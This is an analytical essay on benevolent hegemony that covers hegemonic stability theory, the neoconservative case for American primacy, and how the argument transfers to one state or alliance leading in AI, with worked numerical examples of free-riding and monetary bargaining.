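# Benevolent Hegemony and the Case for One State Leading in AI

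## What hegemony means and how the argument for a benevolent hegemon runs

A benevolent hegemon is a state that dominates other states and, according to its defenders, leaves them better off than they would be without it. Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, traces the academic version, hegemonic stability theory, above all to the economist Charles Kindleberger, and after him to political scientists such as Robert Gilpin. The neoconservative writers Kristol and Kagan (1996), in *Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy*, proposed "benevolent global hegemony" as the aim of American foreign policy. Supporters of a newer version hold that one state or alliance should stay ahead of all others in artificial intelligence (AI), and that other countries would be safer or richer as a result.

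### Hegemony, unipolarity and empire

A hegemon is a state that has far more power than any other and uses it to set and enforce rules for the rest. Its domain need not be the whole world. In classical Greece, Sparta led a league of city-states and, as Davidson notes in *Empire*, took little interest in their domestic politics.

An empire controls more of its subordinate states' affairs than a hegemon does. Athens also led a league, but it imposed supervised, Athenian-style democracy on members that were independent only in name. Davidson adds that replacing tyrants with democrats did not make the relationship any less imperial. The political scientist Michael Doyle, quoted in Postcolonial Brittany, made the test explicit by saying that an empire controls both the internal and the external policy of its subordinates.

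Unipolarity is a distribution of power in which only one state is a great power. The standard example is the world after the Cold War. In 2011, when Monteiro described it in *Unrest Assured*, the United States accounted for close to half of all military spending. The term doesn't specify how the great power uses its capacity. According to Monteiro, it can defend the existing borders, alliances and distribution of power, try to change at least one of them in its own favour, or disengage and let other states change them. A state that disengages is not a hegemon, because it sets no rules for others.

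Monteiro reserves "hegemon" for a state that can control the external behaviour of every other state. The United States fell short of that standard even at its peak, since other states kept a good deal of freedom on matters they cared about more than Washington did. Most of the debate uses the word more loosely, but the stricter sense is still relevant because a large enough lead in AI might give a state that kind of control.

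### What a hegemon supplies and what it takes

Defenders of hegemony usually point to goods that the dominant state provides. Nobody can shut others out of a public good, such as national defence, and one person's use of it leaves no less for the rest. One person's use of a club good also leaves no less for others, but the provider can keep people out, as a cinema does. Changes in technology and law can determine whether a good is public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry gives the example of radio, which was a public good while broadcasters had no easy way to stop anyone from tuning in, and ceased to be one in the digital age.

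International finance has a similar ambiguity. A common system for sending payment messages benefits banks everywhere, and it can look like a public good while everyone has access. But *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) recounts how the United States used its financial power to cut Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system for international transactions. A good that its supplier can withdraw from one country is a club good, and the supplier can attach conditions to membership.

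Hegemonic rent is income or advantage that a hegemon draws from its position, beyond what it would earn as one state among equals. For example, foreigners hold American government bonds partly because the bonds are safe and easy to sell, and accept a lower return in exchange. NBER's *Valuing the Dollar’s Reserve Currency Status* (2026) likens this to a fee that the rest of the world pays for access to dollars. Such rent does not prove exploitation, because those who pay well above cost for something may still benefit from it.

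A related idea is national partiality, which means giving the interests of one's own nation more weight than the equal interests of foreigners. For example, a government shows national partiality if it could save ten lives at home or ten abroad for the same money and chooses the ten at home by default.

### Three meanings of "benevolent"

Calling a state benevolent might mean that it has good motives, that its power has good effects, or that it holds its power on terms other states accept. A state can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, as an invented case shows. Maren has the only real navy on a sea that it shares with five small trading states, and pirates are taking their ships.

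Suppose that Maren's government sincerely wants to protect its neighbours. Without asking them, it orders all merchant ships into slow convoys. The plan is a bad one that makes cargoes rot and trade collapse. Maren's motives are good, but the way it made the decision and the results are not.

Maren's government might instead care only about Maren's own cargo. It hunts down the pirates without consulting anyone, and it would shell a neighbour's harbour if that were profitable. The sea is still safe and the neighbours grow rich, so the effects are good even though the motives are selfish and the neighbours have no say.

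Or suppose that all six states sign a treaty under which Maren commands the patrols for a fee, and the other five can end the arrangement by majority vote each year. Maren signed for the money and its captains are lazy, so piracy continues as before. The treaty has brought the neighbours neither goodwill from Maren nor safety, but they can dismiss Maren when they vote in the spring.

People easily confuse these meanings, partly because they often classify hegemons by their conduct. World Politics Review's *Hegemony Might Not Be All It's Cracked Up to Be* describes the usual division, in which cooperative behaviour such as helping to found international institutions counts as benevolent, and coercion such as military action against "rogue states" counts as malevolent. The United States has done both, so the division is better suited to classifying policies than states.

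In *World Order and Hegemony as an Institution of International Society*, Clark uses "primacy" for material predominance alone and "hegemony" for a status that other states confer on a leader in return for special responsibilities. In 2008, Clark said that no such hegemony yet existed, and that the United States had primacy but turning it into hegemony would take political work by Washington and everyone else.

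When a small state accepts a much stronger one's terms, it may like them or it may have no safe way to refuse, and it is hard to tell which. Republican political philosophy (unrelated to the American party) offers a stricter test. Its central concept is domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not anyone uses that power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry gives the example of a colony that an empire mostly leaves alone but could tax or command as it pleased. Joseph Priestley made the same complaint on behalf of the American colonists in 1769, arguing that a power that could make them pay one penny could make them pay their last.

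On one republican view, power over people stops being domination when those people control it. In an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only at a day's notice, however hard she pleads. Bob can now refuse her, but he does so on her instructions and answers to her for it. Other republicans require only publicly known rules that reliably bind the powerful. A hegemon could in principle meet either standard, but a kind disposition would not be enough, since a government can change its mind or lose office.

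### The argument in four premises

The case for a benevolent hegemon comes down to four premises:

1. The world needs certain goods, such as safe trade routes and protection from aggression.
2. Only a dominant state will supply them.
3. This particular state would supply them, and would not merely exploit its position.
4. Its power would stay bounded enough for others to correct its errors and abuses.

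If all four claims hold, other states do better to accept the hegemon's lead than to resist it. Someone who accepts only the first two agrees that some hegemon would be useful, but can still think that every actual candidate would be a bad one.

The usual support for premise 2 is the free-rider problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a small calculation. Two parties would each gain 100 from a good that costs 150. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If only one pays, the payer loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each therefore does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither provides the good. But if one party is a very large state that would gain 200, it comes out 50 ahead even after paying the whole bill, so it pays. The small state still gets its 100 free, so in this example it gains more than the large one.

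That calculation shows that a dominant state can be enough. Premise 2 is the stronger claim that only a dominant state would be enough. But two ordinary states that can sign agreements and punish cheats might also reach the outcome in which each gains 25. Snidal (1985) pressed this objection in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*. Snidal separated a "benevolent" strand of the theory from a "coercive" one and argued that both assume that the goods at issue are public and that states cannot act collectively to provide them. The first assumption limits the theory to public goods, and Snidal thought the second was likely to fail even there. In Snidal's simple models, a hegemon's decline can leave states collectively better off, with a better distribution as well.

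Premise 3 is difficult because a state cannot acquire the power to do a hegemon's useful work without also acquiring the power to extract concessions from others. In a more technical paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model a hegemon that can threaten to cut a target off from several things at once, such as loans and key imports. These threats let it enforce bargains that the parties could not otherwise trust each other to keep, which makes more trade possible, but they also let it extract money and political concessions.

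Clayton and colleagues answer this worry by arguing that restraint can serve a hegemon's own interests, whatever its character. Countries that fear coercion build costly alternatives to whatever the hegemon controls, and every country that leaves makes the hegemon's network less valuable to those that remain. This can leave every country poorer, including the hegemon. A hegemon that credibly limits its demands, for instance by submitting to the rules of international organisations, keeps its partners and so the source of its power. On this reading, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization express American power as much as they limit it.

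The argument is good, but it works only while the hegemon's partners can leave. If they have no alternative, the hegemon loses nothing by exploiting them. So the most hard-headed defence of premise 3, which relies on self-interest, presupposes part of premise 4.

Even a modest ability to leave can limit a hegemon's power. Clayton and colleagues find that leverage over an essential input rises steeply as the supplier approaches complete control. A country that depends on a supplier with 95 percent of the market has almost no alternative and must accept the terms offered. At 85 percent, it has real options and the supplier has much less leverage. Their example is Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after its 2014 invasion of Crimea. As a result, the financial sanctions of 2022 hurt Russia less than their designers might have hoped. The example is awkward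 for both sides because it shows that states can weaken a hegemon's hold without matching its power, and that aggressors can do this as well as states that have been wronged. Anyone who wants premise 4 to be true has to accept that a hegemon weak enough for others to correct will sometimes be too weak to stop something terrible.

### The argument restated for AI

Three more terms are necessary here. Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. An export control is a government rule that forbids the sale of certain goods or technologies abroad, or requires a licence for it; American controls on semiconductors, the chips that compute consists of, are the leading case. With these in hand, the four premises become:

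1. The world needs protection from dangerous uses and failures of AI, and a share in what AI makes possible.
2. Only a state or alliance with a clear lead can provide these things, because close rivals would race each other and neglect safety.
3. This state would use its lead to protect others and share the gains, and not merely to enrich itself or subdue them.
4. Others would keep enough power to correct the leading state if it erred or abused its lead.

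The two goods in premise 1 are of different kinds. Protection from a worldwide AI disaster would be a public good, because nobody could supply it to one country and deny it to the neighbours. Access to a frontier model is a club good, because the developer can turn customers away or switch the service off. A state might therefore supply the protection faithfully and still ration access in its own favour, and how it handles one good is weak evidence of how it will handle the other.

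The AI version depends most on premise 4. With past hegemons, a mistake about the other premises was harmful but seldom final. If the hegemon turned out to be greedy, other states could arm, form alliances against it or build substitutes for what it sold. Something similar is happening in AI. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse company earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms were responding to the American semiconductor controls with more research and development at home. These are firms' own accounts, and they don't show whether the effort will succeed.

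Such responses might stop working under AI unipolarity, in which one state is so far ahead in AI that no other state or group can match the resulting power. Clayton and colleagues expect dependence on dominant suppliers to matter more as economies come to rely on AI. Their result about market shares is somewhat reassuring, since even a minor second supplier would give smaller countries an alternative. But I would be wrong to rely heavily on that result if AI becomes a means of force as well as a service.

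A second-tier AI model may be of little use to a country attacked with a top-tier model, whereas a payment system with a tenth of the market can still move money.

The premises are also in tension. A wider lead makes it more plausible that the leader can slow down for safety without losing its position and can hold others to the rules, as premise 2 requires. But it also leaves everyone else with less bargaining power. A defender of the AI version has to describe a lead large enough for the leader to provide protection but small enough to leave others a remedy against it, and has to explain what would keep the lead within those limits after a change of government.

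## Hegemonic stability theory: why a dominant state might serve everyone

The claim that the world economy needs a dominant state began as an explanation of the Great Depression. Kindleberger, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lived through the slump and after the war worked at the State Department on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Western Europe. Cohen thinks those years impressed on him how much one rich state can do for an unruly world economy when it tries. Kindleberger's 1973 history, *The World in Depression, 1929–1939*, blamed the depth and length of the slump on a lack of leadership.

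### Kindleberger's account of the 1930s

The central event in the book is the financial crisis of 1931. It began in Vienna, a fairly minor financial centre, and nobody contained it there. German banks held deposits in Vienna, and London's merchant banks had lent to German banks and firms, so the trouble spread from city to city. Fear spread too, because investors could not tell which other banks were weak. The crisis reached Berlin, then London and New York.

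Kindleberger argued that Britain had steadied the international economy in crises before 1914 but no longer had the resources to do so by 1929. The United States had the resources but didn't yet see this as its job. Eichengreen and DeLong quote his summary in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*: "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't." Each government protected its own economy, and Kindleberger thought they all ended up poorer as a result.

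The 1973 book gave a leader three tasks: keeping a market open, lending long-term and lending in a panic. Kindleberger later added two more, for a world of floating exchange rates and closely linked capital markets. Gilpin (1987), in *The Political Economy of International Relations*, quotes the later version. The full list is:

1. An open market for distress goods, which are goods that producers are desperate to sell because demand has collapsed elsewhere.
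2. Steady long-term lending to other countries, which ideally rises when business is bad.
3. Some management of exchange rates, so that currencies don't swing wildly against each other.
4. Some coordination of countries' monetary policies.
5. Last-resort lending, which means supplying cash in a panic, when nobody else will lend.

Kindleberger preferred to call this "leadership" or "responsibility", and others introduced the word "hegemony". DeLong, in *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*, reads him as describing a willingness to act for the whole system, often at some sacrifice. That is close to having benevolent motives, but Kindleberger did not require them. In his 1973 book, a leader may set standards for others "consciously or unconsciously", as long as it carries more than its share of the burden.

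The theory's founder also considered a dominant state a second-best solution. In 1973 he saw three hopeful futures: renewed American leadership, European leadership, or the transfer of economic sovereignty to international institutions. He found the last the most attractive but perhaps the least likely.

The economist Milton Friedman gave a well-known rival account of the Depression, blaming it on mistakes in monetary policy. INET's *Charles Kindleberger, the Dollar System and Financial Crises* contrasts this with Kindleberger's view that banking and finance are inherently unstable. If Friedman was right, better decisions by the American central bank might have prevented the worst of the Depression without the United States leading other countries.

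Kindleberger became careful about how much leadership explained. *The 1930s and the 1980s* (Kindleberger, 1988) offers American leadership and the growth of economic knowledge as possible reasons why the years after 1945 went so much better than the years after 1918. The historical comparison can't separate these explanations, because it consists of two stable periods with a dominant economy and one unstable period without one, and much else changed between the periods.

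### Why one large state would pay

The theory therefore needs a mechanism, and the usual one comes from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson described an exception to the free-rider problem, the "privileged group", in which at least one member gains so much from the good that it would pay the entire cost.

Suppose an international good, such as a reliable payments system, costs 10 to supply. A hegemon gains 12 from the good, so it pays the 10 and comes out 2 ahead. A second power gains 6 and pays nothing. The hegemon may resent this, but it has no reason to stop paying.

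Now suppose the hegemon declines until it gains only 6. It would lose 4 by paying alone, so it stops. The second power also gains 6 and would lose the same amount. If each considers only what it can do by itself, neither provides the good.

Together, however, the two powers still gain 12 from something that costs 10. If they pay 5 each, both come out 1 ahead, and any other split works as long as neither pays more than 6. Each also has a reason to contribute, because it knows the good will vanish if it refuses. But they may still fail to supply it. Each would rather pay 4 than 6, so they may still be haggling when the panic starts. Or each may hold on to its money because it doubts that the other will keep its promise.

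Olson called this case an intermediate group, in which nobody gains enough to pay for the good alone, but the members are few enough to notice when one of them fails to contribute. Larger groups have more trouble. If eight powers each gain 1.5 from the same good, their total gain is still 12. But if one drops out, the other seven still gain 10.5 and might go ahead without it, so each of the eight has a reason to be the one that drops out. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, describe Kindleberger's fear that in a world of small and medium-sized countries, everyone hopes someone else will pay.

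The mechanism fits Britain's role in the 1930s better than America's, because Britain had shrunk like the hegemon in the example. If Kindleberger was right, the United States was already large enough to gain from stabilising the system, but it didn't do so. A privileged group supplies the good only if its largest member recognises its own interest and can get the policy through its domestic politics.

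A state's size also doesn't determine what kind of order it will provide. In the 1987 book, Gilpin limited the theory to liberal economies, meaning open ones that treat trading partners alike. International trade has always existed in some form, even without a hegemon, but Gilpin argued that a liberal system needs a dominant state that believes in open markets and other major powers that want them. A hegemon without a liberal commitment is more likely to build something like the Soviet bloc. Gilpin counted only two cases that met all these conditions, Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945.

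### Gilpin's harder version

Kindleberger's leader accepts an unfair share of the costs. Gilpin, a realist who explained world politics by the power and interests of states, argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that Britain and the United States ran the international system because they profited from it. They provided security and protected property rights in exchange for revenue, much as earlier empires had. Other states that were able to use the system also benefited, but that was not why the hegemon maintained it.

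A hegemon can draw benefits from other states in several ways. It earns seigniorage, the profit from issuing money, when other countries use its currency, though the dollar's use abroad has also had costs for the United States. It can also give friendly states access to its large home market and to loans, and deny both to unfriendly ones.

The outcome of the worked example changes if the hegemon can force the second power to pay 8 of the cost. The hegemon still gains 12 from the good and the second power 6, so the hegemon comes out 10 ahead and the second power 2 behind. The good and the combined surplus of 8 are unchanged, but the second power would be better off without the good.

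Gilpin also thought that no hegemon could keep this up indefinitely. A rising state expands as long as each further step brings in more than it costs. Eventually returns diminish and expansion stops. After that, the cost of defending what the state already has tends to grow faster than its income.

Part of the reason is free riding. The hegemon will defend the system for its own sake, so its allies have little incentive to contribute. Gilpin's examples include Athens, which complained that its allies paid too little towards defence against Persia, and the British crown, whose attempt to make the colonists pay for their own defence helped start the American Revolution. Military power also becomes more expensive as rivals copy the hegemon's techniques and the hegemon has to find new ones.

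At home, defence competes with consumption and investment for national income. Voters and courtiers both resist cuts in consumption, so investment tends to suffer. The economy then grows more slowly, which leaves the country with less income to divide among the three than it otherwise would have.

In the middle of the seventeenth century, the Dutch Republic led Europe in finance and industry, its ships were technically the best, and its goods outcompeted all others on world markets. But it had to fend off more and more enemies, and the government raised land taxes to pay for fleets and armies. The taxes pushed up food prices, so workers demanded higher wages and Dutch goods became less competitive. The country never became poor, but it lost the large surplus that had paid for its position, and Britain overtook it.

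An open economy speeds up the process, because trade and investment carry the leader's technology abroad. Countries that adopt existing methods can grow faster than the country that had to invent them. Gilpin argued that a liberal world economy thus undermines the political power it rests on. Because the cycle depends on techniques spreading, an AI lead that others could not copy might interrupt it.

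Eventually a challenger becomes strong enough to want different rules. The old leader's prestige still reflects its former strength, so the leader expects deference it can no longer enforce. Gilpin thought that war had historically settled who would run the system next.

Gilpin misjudged the timing of American decline. In 1987 he wrote that American hegemony had gone into decline after only three decades, and most specialists agreed, though the British scholar Susan Strange called the lost hegemony a myth that same year. The evidence for decline seemed strong because, as Cohen recounts, the American share of world output had fallen from about a third in 1950 to less than a quarter by 1975. But much of that fall came from other countries recovering from the war. By the end of the 1980s most of the downward trends had levelled off, and in the 1990s the American lead appeared to widen again.

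Gilpin could reply that he had described a tendency, not a timetable. *War and Change* says that other developments can counteract its "laws", and that declining societies sometimes renew themselves. This is reasonable, but it makes the cycle hard to test, because any decline counts as evidence for it and any recovery can be treated as a postponement. The parts of the mechanism are easier to check, and two of them, the spread of technology and the reluctance of allies to pay, are well known. It is much harder to know how long a hegemon has left. By Gilpin's count, British hegemony lasted over a century, and Venice may have dominated the trade of the western Mediterranean for a thousand years.

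### Whether several states could do the job

A hegemon's partners may keep the goods it supplied even if its decline is certain. Snidal's critique of the theory rests on the possibility of collective action, and he called hegemony a special case. In the example, two powers that each gain 6 can supply the good if they agree to do so. The bargaining theorist Thomas Schelling had described such a core of contributors as a "k-group", in which each member's contribution can depend on what the others contribute.

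Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, thought Snidal's argument for this conclusion was faulty. They reached the same conclusion with a different model, so it doesn't depend on Snidal's mathematics.

Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replied that the critics had overstated their case. States lack information about one another, and each has to guess what the others will do. In the example, each of the two powers gains 6 but has a reason to pretend that it gains less, in order to pay less. If each claims to gain only 4, the total appears to be 8, and a project that would have benefited both looks like a waste of money. A hegemon that gains 12 doesn't need to know what anyone else is willing to pay.

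Gowa's reply shows that small groups can fail, but not that they usually do. Bailin argues in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* that several great powers can act together as the world's stabiliser if they have a suitable institution to work through, even if none of them is strong enough to do it alone.

*Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) models a leading state that repeatedly chooses, over an unlimited future, which countries to include in a group and how much effort to ask of them. More countries generally take part as the leader grows weaker, which counts against the simple version of the theory. But a very large leader builds institutions and assembles a few countries that contribute a lot, while a smaller leader gets a broad membership that contributes little. A hegemon's decline might therefore lead more countries to sign agreements that require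 less of them.

### Goods that a supplier can withhold

Snidal also complained that the theory applies only to public goods, while many of the things a hegemon supplies are not public. Countries outside the World Trade Organization don't get its benefits, and China went without them during its long effort to join. Stone and colleagues suggest considering how hard it is to exclude a country from a good. Nobody can keep a country from benefiting when others cut their carbon emissions, but keeping one out of a trade agreement is possible, though tedious, since it means negotiating separately with everyone.

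Some international goods are public only because governments made them so. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a tariff cut offered to one member of the trading system applies to all of them. Small countries can therefore benefit from the large ones' bargaining without taking part. The large ones accept this because making a separate deal with each partner would leave them worse off.

Free riding is much less of a problem with club goods, because the provider can exclude those who don't contribute. This weakens Kindleberger's reason for needing a hegemon. But a hegemon that can expel members also has a better way to exploit them, which gives more reason to worry about Gilpin's version of the theory.

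Critics of the theory made a similar point about free trade. A country that buys a large part of the world's exports can tax imports and force foreign sellers to cut their prices. A hegemon that cared only about its own income might therefore prefer a tariff to free trade. The political scientist John Conybeare argued that hegemons may have the strongest incentives to exploit weaker nations. Gowa answered that a hegemon also has to think about its reputation and the long run. Her article draws on theories of dominant firms, which may charge less than they could to keep competitors out of the market.

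The British record suggests that restraint cost Britain little. Gowa cites Donald McCloskey's estimate that choosing free trade over the most profitable tariff cost Britain no more than 4 percent of national income, and Douglas Irwin's estimate of about 0.5 percent in the very short run and much less later. Irwin found that Britain came out ahead if its example also persuaded other countries to cut their tariffs. On those figures, Britain looks more like Olson's largest member, which pays because it profits, than like Kindleberger's self-sacrificing leader.

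### Whether institutions can outlast a hegemon

Robert Keohane named hegemonic stability theory in 1980 but did not believe it. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he argued that international institutions could sustain cooperation after the state that founded them had declined. States that expect to deal with each other for years have a reason to keep their promises, because cheating would lose them future bargains. Institutions help by making the rules explicit and breaches easier to spot, and by sparing governments from starting every negotiation from scratch.

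Keohane's argument still leaves the hegemon the important job of setting up the institutions. Kindleberger agreed that this was the difficult part. In a 1986 passage that Gilpin quotes, he noted that the World Health Organization took eighty years to get working, although every country stood to gain from controlling disease. Maintaining an institution is easier than creating one, but he added that institutions tend to decay without attention and money.

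The nineteenth-century trading and monetary arrangements survived long after Britain's relative decline began, which supports Keohane. The period after 1971 is weaker evidence than it appeared to be in 1984. The postwar institutions carried on, but so did American dominance, so their survival could not show what would happen to them without a hegemon. Keohane later conceded that Strange had been right about his title.

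Kindleberger thought that a leader's crucial work was managing emergencies, since routine maintenance can continue for years under its own momentum. The arrangements revived after the First World War seemed to be working until the panic of 1929. In 2012, when Greece's troubles were threatening the rest of Europe, Eichengreen and DeLong saw a repeat of 1931. The European Central Bank doubted its authority to act as lender of last resort, and the European Union's two dozen governments, which had to be consulted, moved far more slowly than the markets. Germany could have taken the lead but did not want to. Institutions with clear powers might have done better, and Kindleberger had found that alternative the most attractive.

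### The monetary record

Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, tested the theory on international monetary systems, where it should do well. He compared the gold standard before 1914, its revived form between the wars, and the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates that the United States and its allies designed in 1944. For each, he asked whether the dominant economy's role explained how the system began, worked and ended.

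He began with a model of two countries that have fixed the value of their currencies. Either can devalue, which means making its currency cheaper so that its exports sell better. This takes business from the other country and damages the monetary stability both rely on. Suppose that a country gains 3 by devaluing while the other loses 3, and that the damage to stability totals 10, divided between them according to their size. If the countries are equal, one that devalues would gain 3 but bear 5 of the damage, so neither devalues.

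If a country with only a fifth of the world economy devalues, it gains 3 and bears 2 of the damage, for a net gain of 1. The large country could win back 3 by devaluing in return, but a second breach would cost it another 8, so it does better not to retaliate. In this model, a hegemon keeps to the system's rules but cannot credibly threaten others who break them, and a world of equals is more stable.

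The hegemon could instead pay the small country not to devalue. A devaluation costs the hegemon 11 in all, so it would be better off paying a little more than 1 to prevent one. Eichengreen found that the more dominant a country is, the more likely it is to prefer such payments to retaliation. This finding fits Kindleberger's generous leader better than a coercive one. The model leaves out some things that might help a hegemon punish, such as a reputation for punishing built up over many disputes.

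The historical evidence is mixed. Britain officially adopted the gold standard in 1821 and for half a century remained almost the only country on it. Others joined in the 1870s, beginning with Germany, mainly because large discoveries had made silver cheap and they feared that continuing to mint it would cause inflation. The price of silver in London fell by 15 percent between 1871 and 1881. Britain's success and the appeal of London's capital market encouraged the change, but Britain did not impose it. The countries that joined also adapted the rules to suit themselves. France, for instance, readily charged a premium for gold.

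The interwar system also fits the theory poorly, but for a different reason. At the 1922 Genoa conference, a weakened Britain wrote most of the monetary proposals, and many countries later adopted parts of them. The United States had declined to send an official delegation. Eichengreen concluded that planning and effort could partly make up for a lack of economic power.

Bretton Woods is the strongest case for the theory. The British plan, written by John Maynard Keynes, would have created a $26 billion fund and might have obliged the United States to finance up to $23 billion of exports. The American plan proposed a total of $5 billion. The final agreement provided $8.8 billion and limited the American obligation to $2.75 billion, which was much closer to what the United States wanted. Yet Eichengreen thought Britain had won surprisingly large concessions for the weaker party, and he stressed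 that even the hegemonic periods depended heavily on negotiation.

He also found that a hegemon's efforts to stabilise the system tend to wear down its ability to keep doing so. This agrees with Gilpin's cycle and means a system can work well under a dominant state for decades while becoming less secure. Bretton Woods broke down after the United States, which had run persistent deficits in its international payments, stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971.

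The evidence from trade is no clearer. The political scientist Stephen Krasner proposed in 1976 that trade is most open while a hegemon is rising, but his theory explained only three of the six periods he examined between 1820 and the 1970s.

### What remains of the theory

Stone and colleagues call the theory "rather thoroughly discredited", and they are right about its simplest form. A dominant state is not sufficient for a stable and open economy, because the United States had the means to act in the 1930s and did not. A dominant state is also not necessary in principle, since a few states can share the work. This research therefore cannot fully support the second of the four premises in the case for a benevolent hegemon, that only a dominant state will supply what the world needs.

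A more modest claim survives, which is that a dominant state can supply some goods without first getting anyone's agreement. This matters most when institutions don't yet exist or when a panic leaves no time to negotiate. David Lake, whose 1993 review more or less ended the academic debate, thought the theory's lasting contribution was to show that the world economy depends on political foundations. Gowa thought the theory's worst flaw was its neglect of politics between states that have no government above them. A trade deal can make two countries richer and still worry one of them, if the other gains more and might spend the money on weapons.

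The question is also practical again. Basis Point Insight's *Prepare For The Global Euro* warns of a new "Kindleberger gap", in which the United States refuses to supply global public goods and no other state can clearly take over. If so, the coming years may provide the test that Keohane's book announced too early.

Whatever its result, the test will not show whether hegemony is just. Gilpin wrote that a great power's "right to rule" rests chiefly on victory in the last great war, and partly on the goods it provides and the values it shares with others. He added in a footnote that legitimacy in this sense has very little to do with justice. In the worked example, the hegemon supplies the good whether the second power pays nothing and gains 6 or pays 8 and loses 2. If the second power is too weak to resist, the arrangement may be equally stable in both cases. Supporters who call the hegemon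 benevolent would have to show which of these bargains it offers, and what the weaker state could do if the terms got worse.

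## The neoconservative case for American benevolent hegemony

American neoconservatives thought the United States offered other countries a good bargain, which those countries would miss if it ended. In *Neocon Nation*, the historian Robert Kagan (2008) defined the neoconservative outlook as a moralistic and idealistic view of world affairs, a belief in American primacy, a readiness to use military force for liberty and democracy, and a suspicion of international institutions. Kagan and the editor William Kristol wrote the best-known statement of the case in 1996. The columnist Charles Krauthammer had started the argument in 1990, though he at first said little about benevolence.

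### Krauthammer's unipolar moment

In *The Unipolar Moment*, Krauthammer (1990) thought the crisis over Iraq's recent invasion of Kuwait showed that only the United States had the military, diplomatic, political and economic means to decide a conflict anywhere in the world. Germany and Japan were rich, but they had avoided getting involved. He disagreed with the many commentators who expected the end of the Cold War to spread power among Japan, Germany, China and a diminished Soviet Union.

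He thought the world needed this power because of what he called "Weapon States", small and hostile dictatorships that could buy missiles and nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Fifty years earlier, only a large industrial country could threaten the whole world, but now a state like Iraq might do so with imported technology. Someone would have to deny such states the technology, disarm those that obtained it, and build defences against the rest.

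Krauthammer did not expect the United Nations to do any of this. He thought nobody would have acted over Kuwait if the United States had not led, bribed and blackmailed them into it. He called the resulting coalition "pseudo-multilateralism", in which a dominant power acts essentially alone and recruits others for appearances. He therefore expected the alternative to unipolarity to be "chaos" rather than a stable balance among several powers. He based this conclusion mostly on one crisis, in which the other powers could count on the United States to act.

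Krauthammer also rejected the idea that foreign commitments would exhaust the leader, a central part of Gilpin's cycle. Defence spending was 5.4 percent of American national output in 1990, roughly half its share under President Kennedy. He blamed the country's debts on low taxes and high domestic spending, and thought unipolarity might last three or four decades if Americans didn't ruin their own economy.

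Krauthammer's *The Unipolar Moment Revisited* (2002) argued that the unipolar moment had become an "era" and that American power was benign as well as necessary. Its main evidence was a natural experiment. In the 1940s, the Germans, Koreans and Chinese were each split between a state close to the United States and one close to its adversary. Fifty years later, West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan were far better places to live than their counterparts.

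This is good evidence that American protection was better than the communist alternative. It is weaker evidence that the world needs a hegemon, because every part of these countries developed in either the American or the communist camp. South Korea and Taiwan were also dictatorships for much of the period, so American protection did not quickly bring them political freedom.

### The 1996 argument, step by step

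Kristol and Kagan wrote for Republicans in an election year. They thought conservatives had settled for a cautious foreign policy and should return to Ronald Reagan's combination of military strength and moral confidence.

Kristol and Kagan began by claiming that peace depends on American power and the will to use it. As evidence, they listed American actions from the previous six months. The navy had helped deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan, American troops had helped deter North Korea, and the United States had sent 20,000 soldiers to enforce a peace agreement in the former Yugoslavia and prevented a coup in Paraguay. They concluded that the main threat to the United States was its own weakness. But it is hard to know how many of these dangers American forces had averted, because an attack that never comes leaves little evidence.

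They also argued that other countries benefit from American hegemony and know it. Most major powers preferred it to the alternatives, and allies worried more that the United States would withdraw than that it would dominate them. The alliances had also outlived the Soviet threat, which many observers had not expected. This evidence is useful because it comes from the weaker parties, but a country may prefer American leadership to abandonment and still want better terms.

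Kristol and Kagan's third step was for the United States to keep spending more on defence than the next six major powers combined, as it already did. They argued that rivals such as China and Iran would be less likely to compete if competing was obviously futile, and that deterring a war costs much less than fighting one. They suggested a version of Britain's old "two-power standard", which required the British navy to match the next two navies combined.

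They put American defence spending at about $260 billion a year, around 3 percent of national output, and proposed adding $60–80 billion, an increase of 23 to 31 percent. This would have returned defence to roughly its 1978 share of the federal budget, a little under a quarter.

None of these steps makes the hegemon benevolent. An unchallengeable military deters aggressors, but it also deters a small country with a legitimate grievance against the United States. Kristol and Kagan therefore needed a reason to expect that American power would serve others. Their fourth step was the claim that America's moral goals and its fundamental interests are "almost always in harmony". Reagan had pressed for change in both friendly and hostile dictatorships, and they thought the United States had gained strategically from this. They wanted future presidents to keep promoting democracy and free markets,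 and to aim eventually for regime change in countries such as Iran, Cuba and China.

The argument leaves out the fourth premise of the general case for a benevolent hegemon, that others keep enough power to correct the hegemon's errors. The third step works against this premise, since it is meant to stop others from trying to match American power. The argument therefore has to rely on the harmony of interest and principle, instead of outside checks, to guard against American errors.

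### Why interest and principle might agree

Kagan (1998), in *The Benevolent Empire*, explained the harmony as enlightened self-interest. He didn't think Americans were less selfish than other people, but he argued that since the Second World War they had come to believe that their own prosperity, freedom and security depended on everyone else's. They rebuilt Europe and Asia so successfully that their allies became their economic competitors. They also risked nuclear attack on their own cities to protect countries an ocean away. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States supplied more than 90 percent of the forces, though Kagan doubted that 90 percent of the interests at stake were American.

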